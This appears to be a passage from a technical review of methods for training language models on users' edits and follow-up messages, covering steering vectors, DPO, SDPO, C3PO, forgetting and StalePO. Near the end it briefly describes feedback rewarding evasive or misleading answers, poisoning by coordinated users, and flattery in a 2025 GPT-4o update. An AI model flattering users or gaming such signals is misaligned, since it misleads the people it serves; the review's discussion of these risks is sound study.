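The products $c_i\cdot h$ separated true tokens from false ones better than those in the other adapters, and steering the model along the $v_i$ made its summaries more factual up to a point. Both results fit the idea of a classifier that controls steering vectors. But Qwen also improved when Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so not all of its gain came from the corrections. Llama and Gemma got much worse with random labels. The summary labels marked artificial errors, which may be easier to learn from than real users' corrections.

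### What a constant can replace

Changing a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W h$ to its output, where $h$ is the layer's input activation. The constant vector closest to this term in mean squared error is $\Delta W\bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$. Adding that vector leaves out $\Delta W(h-\bar h)$, the part that varies with the input.

Suppose the activations are $(2,1)$ for meeting emails and $(2,-1)$ for contract emails, and both kinds are equally common. A weight change that removes 10 words per unit of the first activation shortens every reply by 20 words, so adding a constant would have exactly the same effect. A weight change that removes 10 words per unit of the second activation shortens meeting replies by 10 words and lengthens contract replies by 10, so the closest constant is zero.

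*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives how weight changes relate to activation shifts in the feed-forward layers of current language models. The analysis holds only for small changes. These layers compute $W_d\,m$, where $m$ is an intermediate result that depends on two other matrices. Shifting the layer's input affects the output much as changing those two matrices does, but it doesn't produce the term $\Delta W_d\,m$, which comes from changing $W_d$. A shift after the layer can supply that term, and a shift after the whole block can also account for changes in attention. Both shifts would have to depend on the input to match a weight change fully.

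The paper's main result uses small trainable networks that compute a different shift for each activation. Averaged over six benchmarks, these networks came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on four models, while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. The method is closer to a low-rank adapter than to CAA, although the paper calls it steering.

True constant vectors, trained at every layer, scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on average. They matched it for two of the four models on Winogrande, a test of common sense, but Qwen 3 4B scored 11.8 points lower with them than with full fine-tuning on ListOps, which consists of long nested calculations.

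### Reinforcement learning in image models

The strongest evidence for constant vectors comes from image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied eight public models that reinforcement learning had improved. These models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, predicting at each step how the image should change. The researchers froze the weights of the original models, from before reinforcement learning, and added one vector after each block. The vectors differed between early and late steps but were the same for every prompt and every part of the image.

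They compared two ways of finding the vectors. One averages the difference between the activations of the improved model and the original. The other uses gradient descent to find vectors that make the steered model's predictions match the improved model's. The table shows the percentage of the reinforcement-learning gain that each method recovered for six of the eight models.

| What training had improved | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
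|---|---|---|
| Images people prefer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| Legible text, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| Requested objects and arrangement, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| Images people prefer, FLUX.1 | 79.0 | 96.3 |
| Videos people prefer, Wan2.1 | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Visual puzzles in video, Wan2.2 | 60.8 | 89.8 |

The fitted vectors recovered at least 90% of the gain on all six image models. Averaging sometimes produced vectors that pointed in roughly the right direction but were too short. For legible text, the averaged vectors pointed in the wrong direction, since the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to them kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain.

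It may seem odd that one constant can help a model to write different words for different prompts. The vector contains none of those words, so the frozen layers have to supply them. Meral and colleagues show how attention can do this. Suppose an image token gives a share $m$ of its attention to the prompt, and a constant $\delta$ shifts all the prompt's keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives. The new share $m'$ satisfies

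$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=\frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt d},$$

where $q$ is the image token's query vector and $d$ is its length in numbers. If the exponential equals 3, a share of 50% becomes 75%. For a token whose query is at right angles to $\delta$, nothing changes. The same shift can therefore make some parts of an image follow the prompt more closely and leave others alone.

Reinforcement learning seems to produce weight changes that are unusually close to a constant shift. For the models trained on preferences and on legible text, the fitted vectors removed 87% and 69% of the prediction error relative to the improved model, compared with 44% and 33% for random weight changes of similar effect.

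Adding the vectors also reproduced the side effects of training on human preferences. Images from one model trained this way had 55% of the original colour variation, and those from the steered model had 54%. Both models lost nearly half of the variety among images for the same prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers ran reinforcement learning with the vectors as the only trainable parameters. The vectors achieved 104% of the published models' gain on human preferences and 105% of their gain on legible text. They had 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the published adapters. People who compared the two sets of images rated them about equally.

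Teaching the model new subjects was harder. The researchers fine-tuned FLUX.1 to draw six fictional people, using ten pictures of each, then fitted steering vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in facial likeness from fine-tuning, while a low-rank adapter of the same size recovered 81 to 91%. The steered model got the general appearance right but drew a different person. For four publicly available subjects, such as a cat toy, the vectors recovered 73 to 95% and the adapters 94 to 100%.

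Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already do, whereas learning a new face requires information the model doesn't have. By this reasoning, a constant vector should work better for teaching a model to prefer short replies than for teaching it a new office address. The evidence for this distinction is limited, because the vectors still recovered most of the likeness, and the experiments on new subjects used only supervised fine-tuning.

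All eight improved models had used policy-gradient methods, which sample outputs and make high-scoring ones more likely. Meral and colleagues did not test direct preference optimisation, and language models may behave differently. There is some evidence from mathematics, where Sinii and colleagues reportedly trained steering vectors in language models by reinforcement learning and matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning.

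## Learning from users' edits and follow-up messages, from 2024

Professional translators corrected machine output long before people began editing chatbots' drafts. In this work, called post-editing, a person fixes a program's translation before it is published. *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) tested a neural translation system that updated its weights by gradient descent after every corrected sentence. Twenty-nine translation students used it on English patents, in about 4,500 sentence-by-sentence interactions. The updates reduced edits per 100 words from about 35 to 30, and keystrokes and mouse clicks per sentence from 73 to 61. They didn't significantly reduce the time students needed, while practice between the first and fifth day reduced it by 29%.

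Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors*, repeated the experiment with three professionals and two documents about medical equipment. Their system took two gradient steps after each sentence, in less than half a second. The translators made 4 to 5 fewer edits per 100 words, and all three guessed correctly which of their two sessions had used the adaptive system. They noticed that corrections to product names carried over to later sentences, but that the system sometimes "forgot" a technical term. The time saved was 7.5 seconds per sentence on one document and 0.7 on the other. These figures may reflect differences between the translators more than the effect of the system, because there were so few translators and none of them translated the same document twice.

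### Three signals in one edit

Both of those systems learned only from the corrected sentence, not from the faulty one. A designer can use more of the information in an edit. When a user deletes 40 words from the email assistant's 100-word draft, the edit supplies an example for fine-tuning, a comparison for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a penalty for reinforcement learning to reduce. The penalty is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the draft, which is 0.4 here.

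Examples and comparisons change the weights in different ways. A language model's log-probability for a reply $y$ to an email $x$ is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. If the draft and the edited reply share their first 20 tokens, the first 20 terms are the same in both sums. Fine-tuning on the edited reply makes those tokens more likely along with the rest. In DPO they cancel, so only the text from the first change onwards affects the weights.

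Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, used translators' edits in both ways. They argue that comparing a translation with its edited version is more reliable than asking someone to judge between two finished translations, because the editor set out to improve the original. To train on these comparisons, they used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two versions instead of widening it without limit. The table gives an automatic quality score out of 100.

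| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Comparisons only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Examples only | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Examples, then comparisons | 97.5 | 94.4 |

The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. Training on comparisons did little to fix this, because it only changes the ranking of two answers. If the model was unlikely to write either answer before, it may still be unlikely to afterwards. Fine-tuning the model on examples before using comparisons made good translations likely, and the comparisons then brought a small further gain.

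### How much each signal can teach

Misra and colleagues worked out how many edits each signal needs. Their analysis rests on an assumption about users. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user who receives the draft $y$ turns it into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy, which balances a low edit cost against staying close to the original model. They assume that

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

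If the ideal assistant would write a certain short reply three times as often as a long one, users must turn that long reply into the short one three times as often as they do the reverse. Edited pairs therefore follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which justifies using DPO even though a person wrote one of the two replies.

This is a strong assumption. The ideal policy gives some probability to every reply the original model could write, so a user who often shortens long replies but never lengthens short ones violates the assumption.

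The analysis also assumes that the user turns any draft into the best possible reply with a probability of at least $\gamma$. One round of editing then removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance between the assistant's replies and the ideal ones. The edited replies are nearly ideal if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but may be almost as far off as the drafts if it is 0.1.

Fine-tuning on the edited replies can only teach the model to reproduce them, so the theorem for this signal includes an error that more data doesn't remove. The upper bound on this error is proportional to $1-\gamma$ and to the original model's distance from the ideal. This method is therefore a good choice when users edit thoroughly or the drafts were already nearly right.

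DPO has no such leftover error in its theorem, because it learns from the direction of the change. The number of edits it needs depends on coverage, which is how much the recorded pairs reveal about other replies the trained model might write. Learning from the amount of editing also avoids the leftover error, and works best when the original model already writes good replies fairly often and a simple function can predict how much people will edit.

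In all three theorems, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many edits. The theorems give an amount of data that is enough, but not the minimum needed, so they can't prove that one signal will work better than another on a particular dataset.

### Thorough and partial edits

Misra and colleagues tested examples and comparisons on the kinds of summaries and emails that Gao and colleagues had used for CIPHER. The user's hidden preferences again depended on the source of the document. Llama 3.1 8B was the assistant, and Qwen 3 32B simulated two kinds of user. The thorough user edited for every preference at once, while the partial user chose only some of them each time. Each supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. The test used 200 new documents and only the thorough user. The table gives the mean edit cost, averaged over three runs.

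| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning on thorough edits reduced the amount of editing summaries needed by over 40%, but fine-tuning on partial edits made almost no difference, as the theory suggests. DPO did better on partial edits, but on summaries with thorough edits it did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. One possible cause is instability, since models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the text off where the repetition began.

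The last two rows combine the signals. One model can train on the sum of the two losses, with a constant that sets how much the examples count. Training this way was by far the best method for summaries, but it barely improved results with partial edits of emails. Misra and colleagues suspect that the constant they chose on held-out edits was not the best one for the test.

The other approach trains three separate models, one on examples, one on comparisons and one on both. While the assistant is in use, a program chooses a model for each new draft and records how much the user edits the result. After $t$ drafts, it picks the model with the lowest value of

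$$\text{average cost}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has used that model. The second term favours models it has rarely tried. Suppose model A has an average cost of 0.40 after 90 drafts and model B has 0.45 after 10. With $\alpha=0.2$, the values are about 0.355 and 0.314, so B writes the next draft. If B keeps doing worse, its bonus shrinks and the program returns to A.

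Choosing between models was not the best method in any column, because it uses the worse models for some drafts. But on average it was never more than about 0.08 behind the best method, while the model trained with both losses was 0.15 behind on partially edited emails. The results were similar when a different language model simulated the test user.

No person edited anything in these experiments, so they don't show how closely real users would satisfy the assumption. Misra and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from the edit cost, which was difficult to implement. They used the cost only to help choose between finished models.

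### Using the next message as hindsight

Many people who dislike an answer reply "shorter, please" or paste in an error message instead of editing it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which trains directly on such replies without anyone labelling them as good or bad. It relies on the model often being able to give a better answer once the user's complaint is in its context.

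1. The program takes the conversation so far, $x$, the assistant's answer, $y$, and the user's next message, $o$.
2. It runs the model on $x$ and records the probability of each token of $y$.
3. It adds $o$ to the prompt, with a label saying that this is a future message, and records the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. It scores each token by the change in log-probability.
5. It updates the weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

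In symbols, the score of token $y_i$ and the update are

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_iA_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user then complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model assigns the following probabilities to the first tokens of its answer.

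| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The update barely changes the probability of "YES" but makes the comma after it much less likely. Most of the comma's lost probability goes to the next most likely continuation, which here is probably the end of the answer. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct "YES".

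The user's complaint is not in the context when the model answers later questions. Dherin and colleagues showed that text in the context acts like a temporary change of weights, and SDPO is meant to make that change permanent by gradient descent, recomputing the scores as the model changes. Once the model gives the comma a low probability even without the complaint, the comma's probabilities with and without the complaint are close, and the updates become small. Similarly, the Widrow-Hoff rule stops changing the weights when the errors reach zero.

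Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the expected score of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. They interpret this as a sign that SDPO maximises the user's reward. But this term depends on the answer, unlike the normalising term that cancels in DPO. If an answer pleases the user equally whatever they write next, the term equals the reward and the score is zero. The method can therefore learn only from satisfaction or dissatisfaction that shows in the next message.

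### Training on 14,000 real conversations

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a collection of real chats that other researchers had selected because users' messages contained feedback. These gave about 50,000 examples, each with a conversation, an answer and the next message. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval tests whether the model follows precise instructions. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and programming, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

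| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

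Most of the gains are small. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, gained most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues think smaller models may be less able to interpret a user's reply, which would make the scores less reliable.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, not the four models being trained, so the training was off-policy and the update only approximates the one SDPO calls for. Users were reacting to mistakes that the trained model might never make. SDPO worked anyway. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same logged answers did serious damage, reducing Qwen3 4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and its IFEval score to 73.2, so SDPO was not simply copying the older models' answers.

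Selecting the conversations helped. Qwen3 8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval when trained on the selected conversations, but only 1.4 when trained on a random sample of the same size from the full collection, which also lowered its score on hard prompts by 0.6. Irrelevant follow-up messages seem to do little harm, though. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the scores for the email's tokens were close to zero.

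In further tests, the model adapted to one simulated user at a time. For a user who liked concise, casual and simple summaries, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3 4B to the original in over 85% of cases after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Qwen3 8B also learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. In each test, one language model both simulated the user and judged the answers, on style alone, so the results don't show that a person would notice the same improvement or that the answers stayed correct.

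### Remarks applied too widely

Users' feedback often applies only in certain situations. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who writes, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that learns from this remark may stop using emojis with everyone.

The C3PO method first turns the user's remark into training data. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the remark applies, along with "near-scope" prompts that look similar but should not be affected. If a user wants only code in reply to specific Python questions, "How can I implement backprop in Python?" is a relevant prompt, and "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is a near-scope one. C3PO also adds a fixed set of unrelated prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.

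For the relevant prompts, the model answers once as usual and then revises its answer to follow the remark. These pairs serve as comparisons for DPO. For the other prompts, the model trains on its own original answers, which discourages it from changing them. The combined loss is

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{relevant})+\lambda_1L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated})+\lambda_2L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near-scope}),$$

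where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly to protect existing behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with 100 remarks. They wrote half of the remarks, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The first score in the table measures how much better the answers to relevant prompts followed the remark than the original model's answers did, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much behaviour changed on the other prompts, so lower is better.

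| Method | Relevant prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in the context | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Remark in the context, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on relevant prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the remark in the context was the most effective way to get the model to follow it, but this also changed behaviour where the remark didn't apply, more than any other method except DPO on its own. C3PO was somewhat less effective on relevant prompts but avoided most of these side effects. The model tested is from 2023, and newer ones may be better at judging when an instruction applies.

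When the researchers protected the model's behaviour on the other prompts more strictly, by making it match all of its original token probabilities instead of just training it on its original answers, it followed the remark much less well where it should have.

C3PO relies on GPT-4 rather than the user to determine where feedback applies. If a user says "keep it short" after a reply about a meeting, C3PO trains the weights on GPT-4's guess about whether prompts about contracts are relevant or near-scope. A designer could show users a few of the generated prompts and ask whether the feedback applies to them, but this would give users more work.

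Stephan and colleagues also combined corrections by training one low-rank adapter for each of two remarks and adding the adapters' weights, which is the same operation as adding task vectors. On average over ten such pairs, the combined model followed both remarks about as well as separate models did, with no increase in side effects. Ten pairs are too few to show how many remarks could be combined in one model before they interfere with each other.

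C3PO uses a remark to create comparisons and then discards it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders such methods by how much of the remark remains in the training signal. Some methods reduce the remark to a single number, while others keep its full text in the prompt during training, so the model learns how a particular criticism leads to a particular revision.

### Whether on-policy training forgets less

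When users' corrections arrive continually, each round of training can weaken abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Several studies suggest that a model forgets less when it trains on its own outputs than when it imitates outputs from another source.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and did not penalise moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. A robot model that learned to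 pick up a can showed a similar pattern.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test with images of digits, and 71% with the language models. The designer can measure this divergence without knowing which old abilities to check.

The digit test also shows why the choice of examples matters. The network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and for an even digit, any even answer counted as correct. Suppose that, for one image of an even digit, the original network gives 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to odd digits. Always answering "8" would be correct, but would move the network far from the original, with a KL divergence of 1.61. Answering "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25% of the time would also always be correct, but it would keep the original ratio between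 the two and have a divergence of only 0.22. Fine-tuning copies whatever labels the designer supplies, whereas on-policy training can only reinforce answers that the network already gives, so it tends to stay closer to the original network.

Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on the correct labels closest to its original behaviour, and it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes more from the training data than from the algorithm.

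Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain why the models kept their old skills. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training was not enough to prevent forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it, and this takes less compute than generating them at every step.

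On-policy training does not always preserve old knowledge better than imitation. In a simplified calculation, Chen, Razin and colleagues used one bell curve to represent everything a model knew. By the time the model had learned 90% of a new task, it had lost 64% of the old one under imitation and 70% under on-policy training. When they used one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, the model lost 12% of the old task under imitation and kept it largely intact under on-policy training. They argue that real language models are more like the second case.

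Mixing in some of the model's own outputs can also reduce forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model lost an average of 13.9 points on earlier tasks after plain fine-tuning on a series of tasks. The drop shrank to 2.3 points when the model also trained on a sample of its own answers to the earlier tasks, equal to 1% of the earlier data, and to 0.7 points with 10%. The answers have to be good, however, because training on low-scoring ones worked less well than training on the original examples.

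*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a reason that even correct examples can cause forgetting. In its simplified model, which chooses a single token, several tokens have the same meaning but differ in style. Fine-tuning teaches the preferred style as well as the meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between meanings. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the meaning avoids this. But users who edit for brevity or tone want the style to change, so a designer can't remove style from the training signal.

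These studies measured correctness mainly with automatic checks, not users' corrections. Training on a lightly edited draft should cause less forgetting than training on text a person wrote from scratch, because most of the draft is still the model's own output, but none of these studies tested this.

### Edits from products in use

Companies often have edits to the output of an older system than the one they want to train. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon's translation services. Collecting new edits for every model would be too expensive in a system that handles millions of text segments each month. But because post-editors keep much of the old translation, the edited version may be worse overall than what the new model would write, and better only in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.

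DPO can then make the edited text more likely even though the model already writes something better. StalePO instead mostly lowers the probability of both old versions. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implied rewards of the edit and the old machine translation, the core of the loss is

$$\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

Both rewards start at zero, where the slope is zero with respect to $r_w$ and 0.25 with respect to $r_l$, so the first gradient step only makes the old machine translation less likely. Once $r_l$ has fallen to $-2$, the slope with respect to $r_w$ is 0.15, and the edit also starts to become less likely. Lowering probabilities without limit could ruin the model, as gradient ascent did in the task-vector experiments. A second term therefore penalises any fall in the probability of the new model's own translation, and a third limits how far the probabilities can move at each token.

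Dhaipule and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 edits of English-to-Hindi translations, selected for changes of style and punctuation. With their method, the share of segments that passed all seven of a judge model's quality checks rose by 14.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the edits raised it by 1.8 points, and DPO slightly lowered it. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a gain of 13.8 points. They also found that the share that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points, so better style came with some mistranslation. With 10,000 unselected edits of Turkish translations, the gain was 4.6 points.

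Coding assistants are another source of such data, since programmers routinely accept, reject or rewrite their suggestions. The effect of an acceptance on training depends on how the designer scores it. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1, and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion with a probability $p$ of acceptance scores an average of $3p-(1-p)=4p-1$ points, so the assistant learns to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Raising the penalty to 2 points raises this threshold to 40%. Neither scoring scheme depends on whether the code works or whether the programmer deletes it a minute later.

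People can also manipulate the signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that SDPO can't distinguish malicious corrections from honest ones. If a company trains one model for everybody, a group of users could change its behaviour for everyone else. Feedback can also mislead without malice. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding written principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply, to guide how the model interprets it, but they did not test this.

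They also call for transparency and consent when companies train on conversations. Consent is harder to withdraw from training than from stored notes. A user can delete a note, but training mixes the gradient steps from one person's messages with those from everyone else's, and subtracting them later doesn't undo their influence on the steps that followed. Training a separate adapter for each user would avoid this, because the company could delete the adapter without changing the shared weights.
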